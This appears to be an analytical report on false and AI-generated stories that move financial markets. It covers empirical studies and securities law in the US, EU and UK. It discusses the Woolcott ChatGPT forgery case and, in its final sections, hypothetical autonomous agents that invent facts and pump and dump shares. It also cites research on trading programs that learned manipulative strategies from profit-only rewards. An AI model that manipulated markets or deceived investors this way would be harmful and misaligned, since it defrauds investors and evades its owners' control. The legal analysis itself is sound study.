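In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, Krugman compares investors' reaction with the panic over Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion, which some listeners took for news. The comparison may be unfair to the investors, because a scenario can justify a lower price even if nobody mistakes it for fact.

Van Geelen put the chance of the scenario at 10 to 15 per cent, and by the end of the week a contract on the betting site Kalshi priced a version of it at 11.6 per cent. Suppose an investor had never considered the scenario, thinks it would halve DoorDash's value, and gives it a 13 per cent chance after reading the essay. That investor should pay 6.5 per cent less for DoorDash shares, which is almost exactly how much the shares fell on Monday. But after weeks of falling software shares, few professional investors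 can have been new to the idea. For someone who already gave it a 10 per cent chance, moving to 13 per cent would justify a fall of only about 1.6 per cent.

Coordination could explain the rest. In Abreu and Brunnermeier's model, a public event can make traders sell together even if it contains no new information. On Monday morning, every fund manager could see that millions of people had read the same essay and that it named companies. Even a trader who thought the argument was nonsense had a reason to sell DoorDash before others did. Van Geelen said he would have named only industries, not companies, if he had known that 30 million people would see the essay.

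### How long the effects lasted

*The AI love-hate trade roars* (Choe, 2026) reports that the S&P 500 rose 0.8 per cent on Tuesday and recovered nearly three-quarters of its loss. Meta and the chipmaker AMD had announced a $100 billion deal that made investors more hopeful about AI, so the recovery did not come only from investors reconsidering the essay. Software shares took longer to recover. A large software fund fell 5 per cent on Monday to its lowest point, and Gouws reported on 19 March that it had since risen more than 10 per cent, above its level before the essay. IBM regained 2.7 per cent on Tuesday (Newsday, 2026), which left it about 11 per cent below Friday's price. This slower recovery is what one would expect if the news behind IBM's fall was real.

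The false reports about the White House, the Pentagon and the tariff pause lost their effect within the hour because somebody had the authority to refute them. AP knew who controlled its account, the fire department knew whether there was a fire, and the White House knew what it was considering. Citrini's scenario was set in 2028, so nobody had the authority to refute it and critics could only argue against it. The economist Tyler Cowen objected that AI can't produce a flood of goods and billions in income for its owners unless prices are low enough for most people to buy the goods. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published a rebuttal that week, which Lichtenberg (2026) treated as devastating in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*. The firm argued, among other things, that AI may improve itself quickly without companies adopting it quickly. Van Geelen told Odd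 Lots that this was "extremely true" and that his own expectations were closer to his critics' than to the essay. None of this refuted the scenario, because he had only claimed it was possible.

Later events can lend support to a scenario in a way they cannot for a false report of an explosion. On 26 February the payments company Block announced job cuts, and two days later Fortune (2026) wrote that the week had made the viral essays seem to come true. Van Geelen himself said that people could argue over whether Block was replacing staff with AI or had hired too many during the pandemic.

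A 2018 case suggests how long the harm can last when a claim depends on judgement. An anonymous author on Seeking Alpha, who had bet against the shares, wrote that Farmland Partners, an owner of US farmland, was at risk of insolvency because of loans to its tenants. The shares fell 39 per cent in a day. The company denied the accusation, but outsiders could not settle the matter by direct observation. The author withdrew key claims only in 2021, when he settled a lawsuit.

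These cases support the idea that unverifiable stories last longer, but they can't establish it, because the Citrini episode had too many other causes and the market as a whole recovered in little more than a day. The sell-off also fell far short of making the forecast come true. Goldman Sachs estimated that week that a 10 per cent fall in share prices, if it lasted until the middle of the year, would take about half a percentage point off US economic growth. In proportion, Monday's 1 per cent fall would have taken off 0.05 points if it had lasted.

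### Studies of fabricated articles

Famous cases are the ones that moved prices, so they are poor evidence of how often a false story has any effect. Studies that collect many false articles avoid part of this problem. Several draw on stock promotion schemes in which writers took payment to praise small companies while posing as independent analysts. The SEC took action against some of those involved in April 2017.

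Jonathan Clarke and colleagues, in *Fake News, Investor Attention, and Market Reaction*, compared fake articles on Seeking Alpha with legitimate ones. The fake articles attracted significantly more attention. Readers who commented showed no sign of being able to spot them, and the site's editors were only modestly better, though a program trained on the wording could identify them. But trading volume and prices responded less to fake articles than to legitimate ones, and Clarke and colleagues conclude that the market seems to price fake news correctly. This is surprising if the commenters noticed nothing, but the people whose trades set the price may not have been the ones commenting.

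An earlier version of the study had a slightly different result. Advisor Perspectives' *Does Fake News Move the Stock Market* (2018) reports that prices responded no differently to fake articles than to a matched set of others, over both short and long periods. The companies in the fake articles were worth $41.3 million on average, about a thousandth as much as those in the legitimate articles. By Bouchaud's estimate, about $400,000 of purchases would raise such a company's value by a lasting 1 per cent. If prices barely moved even for companies this small, the articles can't have persuaded many people to buy.

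Kogan, Moskowitz and Niessner (2023), in *Social Media and Financial News Manipulation*, studied articles from an undercover SEC investigation and found that the fraudulent ones raised both retail trading and prices. This result and that of Clarke and colleagues can both be true. If a legitimate article raised a price by 2 per cent and a fake one raised it by 1 per cent, Clarke and colleagues would report a discount and Kogan and colleagues would report an increase. But if the earlier version was right that fake articles moved prices as much as other articles, the market wasn't discounting them, so the size of the effect remains uncertain.

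Kogan and colleagues also found that small investors traded less on all news on these sites, including genuine news, after the SEC revealed the fraud. For small companies, trading volume fell by 23.5 per cent and price volatility by 1.3 per cent. This supports the earlier suggestion that fake accounts make readers distrust honest writers too.

Promoters seem to choose their targets with some care. Moss's *The Role of Accounting Information in an Era of Fake News* also draws on Seeking Alpha. In a summary by the University of Colorado Boulder (2025), he explains that companies with complex accounts and little guidance about future profits are easier targets, and that fake articles become more common in the days before a company reports its earnings. Many people are paying attention then, and nobody outside the company knows the next figures. A language model could easily monitor thousands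 of companies for these conditions.

### Falls, rises and bubbles

Prices fell in most of these cases. The cases show that stories can move prices, but a bubble needs a favourable story and people who keep buying because of it. In theory, false good news should last longer than false bad news, because fewer people can easily trade against it. After false bad news, anyone with cash can buy the cheap shares and gain when the truth comes out. After false good news, a sceptic who doesn't own the shares has to sell them short, with the costs and risks described earlier.

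False good news may also move prices less than false bad news. Arcuri and colleagues examined false news about companies in the US and Europe between 2007 and 2019. Negative items lowered returns for a short time, while positive and neutral ones had no clear effect. The results did not differ significantly between traditional and social media. *The Ripple Effect* also reports that negative fake news affects returns, most strongly for shares that are hard to trade and in uncertain markets. Positive news may have less effect because readers have learned to expect promotion, so they are suspicious of anonymous praise but not of anonymous warnings.

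AI traders may not share this suspicion, since favourable false reports moved Wang and Saxena's agents more than unfavourable ones did. The finding of no clear effect is also an average, which can hide the effects of individual reports. The tariff report lifted the whole US market, and a forged takeover bid, like the one for the oil and gas company Touchstone Exploration, gives buyers a specific price to aim for. Reports like these tend to cause shocks rather than bubbles, because the supposed bidder or the White House can deny them. A hopeful version of the Citrini essay would be more likely to start a bubble. It could describe a small company dominating some future industry, and no one could disprove it for years.

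## Market-manipulation law applied to stories

An optimistic essay about a small company's distant future would be hard to disprove and about as hard to prosecute. Laws in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom prohibit particular kinds of conduct, such as lying about a share, concealing one's own trades or faking demand, but none prohibits starting a bubble. Lying about a share can be illegal even if the price doesn't move. People who praise a share sincerely can start a bubble without breaking any law.

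When a person uses a language model, prosecutors must still prove what that person published, knew and was trying to achieve. The case is harder if an autonomous agent promotes a share without instructions, because there may be no human intent to prove.

### What US law requires

The main US rule is Rule 10b-5, which the SEC adopted under Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. In a case about a post, the SEC has to prove four things:

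- The post was false or misleading, or was part of a deceptive scheme.
- The deception was material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably have considered it important.
- It was connected with the purchase or sale of a security.
- The defendant acted with scienter.

Most courts accept severe recklessness as scienter, where the danger of misleading people is so obvious that the defendant must have been aware of it. Careless mistakes don't count. Investors who sue for damages must also prove that they relied on the deception and that it caused their loss, but the SEC doesn't have to prove either.

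Other rules cover narrower conduct, some with a lower standard of fault:

| Rule | What it prohibits | State of mind required | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 10(b) and Rule 10b-5 | Lies, half-truths and deceptive schemes | Scienter | Securities only |
| Section 9(a)(1) and (2) | Fake trades, or trades that move the price to attract others | A purpose of misleading others or inducing them to trade | Covers trades, not posts |
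| Section 9(a)(3) | Spreading word that someone's trading operation will move the price | An aim of inducing others to trade | Covers dealers, buyers and sellers acting "in the ordinary course of business" |
| Section 9(a)(4) | False or misleading statements | A purpose of inducing trades, and knowledge or reasonable grounds to believe the statement is false | Covers dealers, buyers and sellers |
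| Section 17(a)(1) | Schemes to defraud | Scienter | Covers offers and sales |
| Section 17(a)(2) and (3) | Obtaining money through a misleading statement, or practices that defraud buyers | Negligence | Covers offers and sales |
| Section 17(b) | Describing a security for payment without disclosing the payment | None | Covers payments from the issuer, an underwriter or a dealer |

Section 9(a) is part of the same 1934 Act, and Section 17 is part of the Securities Act of 1933. Section 9(a)(3) comes closest to prohibiting a self-fulfilling story, because it can apply even when the story is true. If a group is buying a share to force up its price, a dealer who advertises this to recruit more buyers may break the rule. The rule covers only information spread "in the ordinary course of business", which probably excludes most forum members who urge one another to squeeze short sellers. A business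 that sells promotion through AI accounts is less likely to be excluded.

The negligence standard in Section 17(a) could reach people who publish AI text without checking it. Suppose a shareholder tells a model to write a daily post about the company. The model invents a large contract, and the shareholder publishes the post unread and then sells at a higher price. The SEC might struggle to prove scienter, but under Section 17(a)(2) it would only have to show that the shareholder failed to take reasonable care. Negligence can bring civil penalties but not criminal charges, which require wilful conduct. Section 17(a) also applies only to fraud in offers and sales, so it would not cover someone who spreads a false story to buy shares cheaply.

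Section 17(b) requires paid promoters to disclose their payment even when everything they post is true. In 2022 Kim Kardashian agreed to pay $1.26 million, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings, to settle charges that she had not disclosed a $250,000 payment for promoting a crypto token on Instagram. Someone paid by a company to promote its shares through a thousand AI accounts has the same duty and must disclose both the payment and its amount. An operator who promotes shares they own, and whom nobody pays to do so, has no duty under this section.

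### A false fact

Suppose an AI account posts that a small battery company has signed a contract with a large carmaker, and the operator knows that no contract exists. This is the easiest of four possible posts to prosecute, because a reasonable investor would care about the contract and the operator's knowledge establishes scienter, the intent to deceive.

The SEC's *Complaint* (2026) against the investment firm RB Capital and others describes a similar claim made without AI. In February 2023, Solar Integrated Roofing, a struggling company, announced that it had secured $10 million of credit from one of the country's four largest banks. The SEC alleges that no bank had agreed to this and that the chief executive, David Massey, knew it. The day after the announcement, the shares rose by as much as 40 per cent, and trading volume grew from about 8 million shares to more than 47 million. In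 a recorded call, Massey allegedly said he would "hate to go back" on the announcement.

Investigators need evidence of what a person knew, because a false statement could be a lie or a mistake. AI may sometimes make that evidence easier to find. Someone who asks a chatbot to invent a contract leaves a written instruction, which can show that they knew the contract was fake. A request for just "positive posts" is more ambiguous, especially if the model added the false claim unprompted.

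### A sincere exaggeration

A second account posts that the battery company is a sleeping giant and will be worth ten times as much next year, and its operator believes this. US courts usually treat vague praise as puffery, which is too general for a reasonable investor to rely on, and a forecast doesn't become fraud just because it turns out to be wrong.

The US Constitution's First Amendment protects opinions about investments, including foolish ones. It doesn't protect fraud, and a speaker can't turn a lie into an opinion by adding "I think". In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about a company's registration documents, the Supreme Court set out three ways an opinion can mislead, and lower courts have applied its reasoning to Rule 10b-5. The speaker might not believe the opinion, it might contain a false fact, or it might mislead people about its basis by leaving something out. "I have studied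 the accounts and think this share will double" could mislead in all three ways if the speaker has never seen the accounts and thinks the company is worthless.

A language model complicates the test of sincerity because it can write a confident opinion that no person holds. The natural test is whether the person who published the opinion believed it. An operator who thinks the company is worthless fails this test, however sincere the text sounds. The case is harder when an operator has no view on any of the 500 companies their accounts praise. A reader would reasonably assume that somebody had formed the opinion, but a court might still dismiss the praise as puffery.

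An emoji can express an opinion about a stock. In August 2022 Ryan Cohen, a large shareholder in the retailer Bed Bath & Beyond, replied to a critical news story that pictured a customer with a shopping cart. He wrote that at least her cart was full and added a smiling moon emoji. On meme-stock forums, the moon means that a stock's price will rise enormously. Cohen sold his entire stake within a week, and investors sued.

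In July 2023 Judge Trevor McFadden refused to dismiss the case. He reasoned that an emoji can be fraudulent if it conveys an idea that would be fraudulent in words, and that investors could plausibly have read Cohen's moon emoji as encouragement to buy or hold. The ruling let the claim proceed but did not decide whether Cohen had deceived anyone. It depended heavily on who posted the emoji, since investors had reason to think that Cohen knew the company well, so the same emoji from an unknown AI account would probably be immaterial.

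### A true statement by someone secretly selling

A third account accurately reports that the battery company's sales have grown by 20 per cent, while its operator sells shares to meet the demand the post creates. US law doesn't require ordinary investors to announce their trades, and the Supreme Court held in 2024 that pure silence does not violate the part of Rule 10b-5 that covers misleading statements. The operator's silence becomes fraudulent if it makes something else in the post misleading. The sales figure alone may be safe to post, but adding "so I'm holding for years" would be a lie about the operator's own plans.

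Prosecutors use the term "scalping" for recommending a trade while secretly planning to do the opposite. In June 2026, a Los Angeles jury convicted Andrew Left, the founder of Citron Research, of scalping. Left mostly published criticism of companies whose shares he had sold short. Gibson Dunn's *Securities Enforcement 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports that he recommended positions he intended to reverse quickly, and that the jury found him guilty on 13 of 17 counts. The Justice Department's *Activist Short Seller Convicted for $21M Stock Market Manipulation Scheme* puts his profits at more than $21 million.

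Law Street Media's *After Andrew Left, Short Sellers Face a New Question* reports that Left testified he had believed everything he wrote. The verdict suggests that sincerity about a company is no defence for someone who deceives readers about their own trading. Fenwick's *Criminal Conviction of Activist Short Seller Andrew Left Signals New Era* explains that the government based its fraud case on his concealed trading intentions rather than his opinions. However, prosecutors also accused him of hiding payments from hedge funds and of working with them while claiming to be independent, so the case does not show whether a jury would convict someone who posted accurate claims and hid only a sale.

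Other short sellers have responded by disclosing more. Muddy Waters used to warn readers that it would begin closing "a substantial majority" of its position once it published a report, and has now added "possibly all", according to Institutional Investor's *After Andrew Left's Conviction, Short Sellers Rewrite the Fine Print*. An AI account's operator could easily add a similar warning to every post, though the warning would make the posts less persuasive.

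In the RB Capital case, a co-owner of the firm, Brett Rosen, allegedly denied selling shares that he was promoting. He repeatedly praised Solar's shares on Twitter between 2021 and 2024. On 21 February 2021 he wrote that he invested millions in companies, including Solar, and stayed in them for years. The next day, the SEC alleges, he and the firm sold at least 470,000 Solar shares, which had cost them about $470, for over $752,000. On 24 August 2022 he promised that the firm would "NOT be dumping any shares into the open market", but they allegedly sold at least 115,000 that day.

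The SEC alleges that Rosen understood the rules, citing a June 2023 recording in which he said that telling people you aren't selling when you are is "a way to get banned for life". It puts the total profit at more than $26 million. The SEC alleges that he carried out the scheme to defraud knowingly or recklessly. It also claims that he obtained money through misleading statements, and there it alleges negligence as an alternative, so it could win that claim even if a jury doubted that he meant to deceive anyone. Rosen and his wife also face a 24-count criminal indictment covering six companies, according to the Justice Department's *La Jolla-Based Couple Charged with $100 Million Fraud*.

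These are allegations, and they describe a pump rather than a bubble. The firm sold more than 1.4 billion shares as its average selling price fell from about $1.60 in February 2021 to about $0.0005 in March 2024. Three years of enthusiastic posts did not keep the price up, but the SEC does not have to show that they did.

### The unresolved Atlas Trading case

The prosecution of the Atlas Trading influencers may decide how far US criminal law applies to promoters who lie only about their own trading. In December 2022, prosecutors charged eight men with large social media followings. The men allegedly bought shares, misled followers about their own positions and how far the price could rise, then secretly sold for a total profit of $114 million. One defendant, Daniel Knight, pleaded guilty in March 2023.

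Prosecutors brought the charges under a separate criminal statute on securities fraud, which requires a scheme to obtain money or property. The trial judge dismissed the case in March 2024. As Quinn Emanuel explains, he reasoned that the followers had lost only accurate information about the defendants' trading intentions. They had paid the market price and received the shares. The Supreme Court had ruled in 2023 that depriving someone of useful economic information isn't enough for fraud.

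An appeals court reversed the dismissal on 2 October 2025. Its opinion, *United States of America versus Edward Constantinescu* (Engelhardt, 2025), relies on a May 2025 Supreme Court ruling that using a material lie to get someone to hand over money is fraud even if they receive something of equal value. The alleged lies had induced followers to spend money on shares, so it did not matter whether the followers ended up poorer or the defendants had wanted to hurt them.

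Under this reasoning, prosecutors can focus on whether a material lie persuaded people to buy. They don't have to calculate a share's fundamental value or prove that its price was too high, which is one of the main difficulties in studying bubbles. They can bring the case even if those buyers later sold at a profit.

The appeals court did not decide whether the posts were false or material. One defendant, Matlock, argues in *Case Status* that they can't be, because messages such as "holding" or "$10+" concern the speaker's plans and hopes, not the company. He adds that the government conceded in court that it would not prosecute someone who publicly calls a share "worth a ton" and then sells.

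Matlock has an obvious interest in this argument, but the ruling does have this gap. A strong reply is that people follow successful traders because of what those traders buy, so a false "holding" could easily change a reasonable investor's decision. As of April 2026, the case had a new judge and no trial date.

AI accounts make the issue more pressing because a model writing in the first person may invent holdings. The WallStreetBets post about Intel that GPTZero flagged, for example, included a claim to own the shares. If that was untrue, the post was false about the poster's holdings but not about Intel. It couldn't be securities fraud under Matlock's theory, but it could under the prosecutors'.

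### Identical opinions from a thousand personas

Suppose one operator posts "I think this share will double" under a thousand invented identities. The operator believes it, so each post may be a lawful opinion, but together the posts give the false impression that a thousand people independently reached the same view.

US law would probably treat the use of fake accounts as a deceptive scheme if the operator wanted to make others buy. Rule 10b-5 covers schemes as well as individual statements, and it doesn't have to mention fake accounts to apply to them. The SEC's 2017 cases against stock promoters are a partial precedent. One writer used his own name and at least nine pseudonyms, including an invented fund manager with almost 20 years of experience. But those writers were also hiding payments, and some had falsely denied receiving them, so the cases didn't depend on the false identities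 alone.

The main dispute would be over materiality. In Matlock's view, investors learn nothing about a company from the number of people who like its shares. But a trader in Keynes's newspaper competition needs to know that number. A court that considered it material would be protecting investors from lies about what other investors think, as well as lies about the asset. It might still find the network immaterial if, like the fake accounts that praised Berkshire Hathaway, it was seen by hardly anyone.

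Section 9(a) expressly prohibits people from trading with themselves to create a false appearance of activity, but it has no matching provision for an operator whose fake personas only talk to one another. That operator would be much easier to prosecute if the personas also traded with one another.

The First Amendment protects anonymous speech, which makes a general ban on fake personas difficult. Prosecutors can avoid this problem by focusing on deception intended to influence trading. A student who runs a thousand bots as a joke about investing would have a much better defence than a shareholder who runs the same bots before selling their shares.

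### The European standard of "ought to have known"

The EU's Market Abuse Regulation sets a lower threshold. Article 12 covers anyone who spreads information that gives, or is likely to give, a false or misleading signal about the supply, demand or price of a financial instrument, if the person knew, or ought to have known, that the information was false or misleading. It explicitly includes rumours and information spread over the internet, and it doesn't require the price to move.

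An operator who published a report of a contract the model had made up, without reading it, could therefore face a fine even if they honestly believed it was accurate. Language models are well known for making things up, so a regulator could argue that anyone using one to write about a company ought to check its claims. In the US, Section 17(a)(2) has a similar effect, but unlike Article 12, it applies only to someone who obtained money or property in an offer or sale.

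Article 12 also deals more directly with secret sellers. It lists as manipulation the practice of taking a position in an instrument, voicing an opinion about it in the media and profiting from the effect on the price, without properly disclosing the conflict of interest. This applies even if the opinion is true and sincere, so the operator who posts accurate sales figures and recommends the shares before secretly selling is at greater risk in the EU than in the United States.

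| Post | US federal law | EU Article 12 | UK criminal law on misleading statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| A false fact | Fraud with scienter; negligence can be enough for sellers | Covered if the person ought to have known | An offence if the person knew or was reckless |
| A sincere exaggeration | Usually lawful | Possible if the signal is misleading and the person ought to have known | Usually lawful |
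| A true statement by a secret seller | Depends on what the post implies about the seller's plans | Covered if an undisclosed position profits from a published opinion | Possible if the person dishonestly conceals material facts |
| A thousand fake personas | Probably a deceptive scheme, but little tested | Probably a false signal of demand | Possible as a deliberately misleading impression |

The lower threshold burdens free speech, since a person may face a fine for a mistake. The regulation partly addresses this by requiring authorities to consider press freedom and journalistic standards when they assess journalists, unless the journalists profited or meant to mislead the market. Ordinary people who post about shares don't get the same explicit protection. EU countries reserve criminal penalties for serious, intentional cases.

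The UK kept a version of the regulation after leaving the EU, so its Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can fine people who ought to have known that a statement was misleading. The standard for a criminal conviction under the Financial Services Act 2012 is higher. Prosecutors must show knowledge, recklessness or dishonest concealment, and also that the person intended to influence investors or was reckless about doing so. The maximum sentence is ten years.

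### The Woolcott case

Christopher Woolcott, who used ChatGPT to help fake a takeover bid, was sentenced in London on 10 November 2026. He pleaded guilty to fraud by false representation and to three counts of making a false instrument (forgery). Prosecutors did not use the market offences in the 2012 Act.

Tech Times UK's *Man Used ChatGPT to Fake £154 Million Oil Company Takeover* (2026) gives the fullest account. Between May and November 2024 Woolcott bought almost £70,000 of shares in Touchstone Exploration, a Canadian oil and gas company whose shares trade in London. He bought them in his own name and those of his wife and son. He then posed as a private equity executive and offered £154 million for the company, about twice its market value.

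To support the offer, he forged a letter from HSBC saying that the bidder had £217 million in an account, and another from an imaginary solicitor at a real law firm. He told investigators that he had used ChatGPT for "document templates and guidance". He downloaded the logos from Google, improvised the signatures and posted the documents himself.

Touchstone's chief executive, Paul Baay, thought a cash offer at nearly double the share price was too good to be true. Woolcott still arranged to meet him at a London hotel. There he used another false name and an American accent, and pressed for a public announcement. He also joined an online group of Touchstone investors, where he planned to leak the bid. The FCA eventually linked three of his invented characters' phone numbers to one handset.

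Woolcott received a two-year prison sentence, suspended for two years (FCA, *Man sentenced over £154m fake takeover bid targeting UK-listed company*, 2026). He must also do 200 hours of community service and pay about £4,600 in costs (Colliander, *Lät ChatGPT fejka miljardbud*, 2026).

British fraud law covers even failed schemes like this one. A person commits fraud by dishonestly making a false representation to make a gain or cause a loss, whether or not anyone believes it. Prosecutors therefore didn't need to show that Touchstone's share price had moved or that an ordinary investor had seen the story.

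Woolcott hoped to gain around £70,000 by doubling Touchstone's value. The company was worth about £77 million, half the value of the bid, so he owned less than 0.1 per cent of it. A small shareholder can have enough motive to attempt a very large distortion, and AI makes such attempts easier.

But the AI only helped with paperwork, while Woolcott invented the people, bought the phone and met the chief executive in person. The documents failed because the offer itself was implausible, which better formatting could not fix. Woolcott owned shares and planned to pump up the price for profit, but like other forged bids, this one would probably have caused only a brief price shock.

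### Which assets the rules cover

The US rules in the table apply to securities, which include shares in companies of any size. Whether they apply to a crypto token usually depends on a test from a 1946 Supreme Court case, *Howey*. Under that test, a token sale is an investment contract, and so a security, if people invest money in a common enterprise and reasonably expect profits from the efforts of others.

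On 27 February 2025, staff in the SEC's Division of Corporation Finance stated that typical meme coins don't meet this test. They compared the coins to collectibles, saying that buyers want entertainment, social interaction or a speculative gain, and that the price depends on demand rather than on managers building a business. On this view, issuers don't have to register the coins, and federal securities law doesn't protect buyers. The statement has no legal force, so a court could disagree, and the staff warned that calling a security a meme coin doesn't exempt it.

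GOAT fits the description well because it had no business behind it and an unknown person issued it. A token tied to an AI agent could be different if its developers promise to improve the agent and share its income with holders. Buyers may then reasonably expect profits from the developers' work, even if the token has a joke name.

In March 2026 the SEC issued a broader interpretation, which the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) joined. According to Gibson Dunn, it sorts crypto assets into digital commodities, digital collectibles, digital tools, stablecoins and digital securities. The SEC staff's earlier description of meme coins fits digital collectibles best. The SEC has continued to pursue crypto fraud. In May it sued a man who allegedly raised $12.3 million with false claims, including that AI trading bots would invest the money.

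The CFTC can act against some fraud that securities law does not reach. It mainly regulates futures and other derivatives, but its Rule 180.1 also prohibits deception and manipulation in ordinary sales of commodities, and several courts have treated cryptocurrencies as commodities. The rule borrows much of its wording from Rule 10b-5 and requires intent or recklessness. In 2021 the CFTC used it against the software entrepreneur John McAfee and an associate. It alleged that they had bought tokens, including the meme coin Dogecoin, promoted them on Twitter and sold as the price rose. McAfee died that year, and the associate settled.

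Someone who secretly sells a meme coin while telling followers to hold it still risks a federal case. But two of the easier grounds for liability with shares don't apply to meme coins. The CFTC's rule has no equivalent of the negligence standard in Section 17(a)(2), so a promoter who carelessly publishes a false claim generated by AI may not be liable under it. Section 17(b) doesn't require paid promoters of a coin that isn't a security to disclose the payment, although general consumer-protection rules on advertising may. The CFTC can bring cases after a fraud but has no general power to supervise the platforms where people buy tokens for immediate delivery. Prosecutors can use the federal wire fraud statute for any kind of asset, but must prove intent to defraud.

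The EU treats meme coins more like shares. Its Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation has applied in full since 30 December 2024, and its ban on manipulation closely follows Article 12, including the "ought to have known" standard and the rule on undisclosed positions. The ban covers tokens that a crypto trading platform has admitted to trading or been asked to admit, whether or not they have any income, and it can reach conduct outside the EU. But a coin that exists only on a site like Pump.fun may fall outside these rules until a covered platform lists it. EU law would therefore have given the least protection to GOAT's first buyers, who traded within hours of its creation.

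Congress has been considering a law that would give the CFTC more authority. In July 2025 the House passed the CLARITY Act by 294 votes to 134. The bill would require exchanges that trade digital commodities to register with the CFTC and list only tokens that are not readily susceptible to manipulation. The Senate has worked on its own version, and its Agriculture Committee approved one part in January 2026. Any bill that has not passed both chambers by 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends, will lapse.

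Even the House bill might leave out the tokens most exposed to AI-written stories. It defines a digital commodity as an asset whose value comes from the use of a blockchain, and wanting to use Solana wasn't why people bought GOAT. A coin whose value depends entirely on a joke could remain outside both the securities rules and the new system for supervising exchanges, leaving buyers to rely on laws against fraud.

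## Who is liable when an autonomous agent posts and trades

Suppose an autonomous agent has a brokerage account and several social-media accounts. It buys shares in a small battery company, falsely claims under invented names that the company has signed a contract with a large carmaker, and sells when the price jumps. A person who did this deliberately would be committing a pump-and-dump. When an agent does it, the owner's liability under US law depends mainly on what the owner ordered, knew or should have foreseen.

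In his 2024 speech *AI, Finance, Movies, and the Law*, Gary Gensler, then chair of the SEC, borrowed three categories from a paper by Robin Feldman and Kara Stein: programmable harm, which somebody designs; predictable harm, which somebody should foresee; and unpredictable harm. He thought most opportunities for deception fell into the first two. A further problem arises when nobody can find the agent's owner.

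### Why the agent is not the defendant

The Securities Exchange Act defines a "person" as a human being, a company or a government body. An AI system is none of these. It can't legally own property or serve a sentence, so a judgment against it would achieve little. *Algorithms Acting Badly* (Diamantis, 2021) describes the underlying difficulty, which is that liability requires an injurious act and only people act.

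Making AI systems legal persons would probably help their owners, who could then blame a defendant with no money. Air Canada made a similar argument, claiming that its website chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own statements. A Canadian tribunal rejected this, according to *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026).

The definition of a person also limits the cases against an agent's owner, because several parts of US law apply only when someone else has broken the law.

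| Route to the owner or a helper | Must another person have acted? | Fault required |
|---|---|---|
| Direct fraud (Rule 10b-5) | No | Intent, knowledge or severe recklessness |
| Negligence (Section 17(a)(2) and (3)) | No | Lack of reasonable care |
| Acting through another (Section 20(b)) | Yes | Knowing use of that person |
| Control-person liability (Section 20(a)) | Yes, and broken the law | None at first, but good faith is a defence for someone who did not induce the violation |
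| Aiding and abetting (Section 20(e)) | Yes, and broken the law | Knowledge or recklessness |
| Failure to supervise (Section 15(b)(4)(E)) | Yes, and broken the law | Unreasonable supervision by a regulated firm |

If the owner and the agent acted alone, direct fraud and negligence are the only readily available routes to liability. The other routes become useful when more people are involved. For example, if a hedge fund's employee deliberately used an agent to pump a share, the employee would have broken the law, and the fund could be liable for controlling the employee or failing to supervise them.

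### An owner who orders the promotion

An owner who tells the agent to talk up shares under false names and then sell the shares commits ordinary fraud. Rule 10b-5 covers people who deceive "directly or indirectly", so the SEC can treat the agent as a tool and doesn't need to rely on the separate rule about acting through another person. Federal criminal law also punishes anyone who wilfully causes an act that would be a crime if they did it themselves.

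The owner might object that the agent made up the contract and that they never read the post. In 2011 the Supreme Court held that only the "maker" of a false statement, meaning whoever has ultimate authority over it, can violate the part of Rule 10b-5 that covers statements. An owner who controls the accounts probably has that authority. An owner who doesn't have it could still be liable under the parts on deceptive schemes, which courts interpret more broadly, as Choudhuri points out in *Securities Regulation and Artificial Intelligence*. Telling an agent to use false identities to hide a planned sale is such a scheme, regardless of what the posts contain.

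The objection is stronger if the owner believed in the company and asked only for honest promotion. In that case, the owner didn't intend the lie, so the SEC would have to prove recklessness or negligence.

Automation can make intent easier to prove. Trillium Brokerage Services used algorithms to spoof the market 46,000 times over several weeks, placing orders it meant to cancel in order to mislead other traders. Yadav (2016), in *The Failure of Liability in Modern Markets*, notes that such trading leaves a record of transactions and a program that regulators can examine. Law360's *Artificial Intent* warns that code reveals less about intent when a program has learned its strategy from data. If the program is a language model, its owner's written instructions can provide some of the missing evidence.

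### An owner who knows the agent may manipulate

An owner might instead ask only for profit, and connect the agent to real money even though it posted false claims in two of ten test runs. This could be severe recklessness, which requires "an extreme departure from the standards of ordinary care" under a court definition quoted by the National Law Review. An owner who saw the false posts knew that the agent could mislead investors, and so has a weaker defense than one who had only read that language models sometimes make things up, which almost every user knows.

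In a March 2026 comment to the CFTC, Stevie Cline, a lawyer at an AI company, argues that existing doctrines fail when a trading system finds a manipulative strategy by itself (Cline, 2026). Cline describes an "intent gap" between what the regulator must prove and what happens in such cases. Wilful blindness, for instance, requires a person to believe that wrongdoing is highly probable and deliberately avoid confirming it, and an engineer who chose a profit target without thinking about manipulation did neither.

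Cline's argument is weaker for an owner who has seen a warning. Recklessness requires less than wilful blindness, and it satisfies the state-of-mind requirement of both Rule 10b-5 and the CFTC's Rule 180.1. The gap in liability is larger for offences that require a specific purpose, such as trading to move a price in order to attract other traders, because an owner can recklessly ignore the risk that an agent will do this and still not want it to happen.

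The negligence standard in Section 17(a)(2) fits better here. If the agent sold the owner's shares for $5,000 more because of the invented contract, the owner obtained money through a false statement, even though the agent wrote it. The SEC would then have to show that a careful owner would have blocked the agent from posting, or at least read its posts.

Gensler's speech suggests that careful owners should install guardrails that reflect current law, test the model before using it, and keep monitoring it and updating the guardrails. He added that people who knowingly release a system that learns and changes are still responsible for guarding against what it may become. The negligence standard can therefore apply to an owner who ran no tests and so never saw a warning. It is less useful to investors who lost money, because most courts don't let private plaintiffs sue under Section 17(a).

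### An owner who could not foresee it

If nobody could reasonably have expected the manipulation, claims of fraud and negligence against the owner both fail, because the owner had no guilty state of mind and took as much care as the law requires. The SEC can sometimes recover the profits of a fraud from an innocent person who received them, but only if somebody committed the fraud. The owner might therefore keep the agent's gains while the people who believed its posts bear the losses.

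This outcome depends on the manipulation being unforeseeable, which published experiments make harder to argue. *How Artificial Intelligence Will Shape Securities Regulation* (Rauterberg, 2025) describes trading programs that held a contract whose value depended on a share's average market price. Rewarded only for total profit, the programs learned to trade heavily at a loss, which moved the average price far enough for the gain on the contract to exceed the loss. Two different training methods produced this result. Byrd's program, which learned to use social-media posts as well as trades, is closer to the battery-company example, though it isn't clear that it learned to pump and dump.

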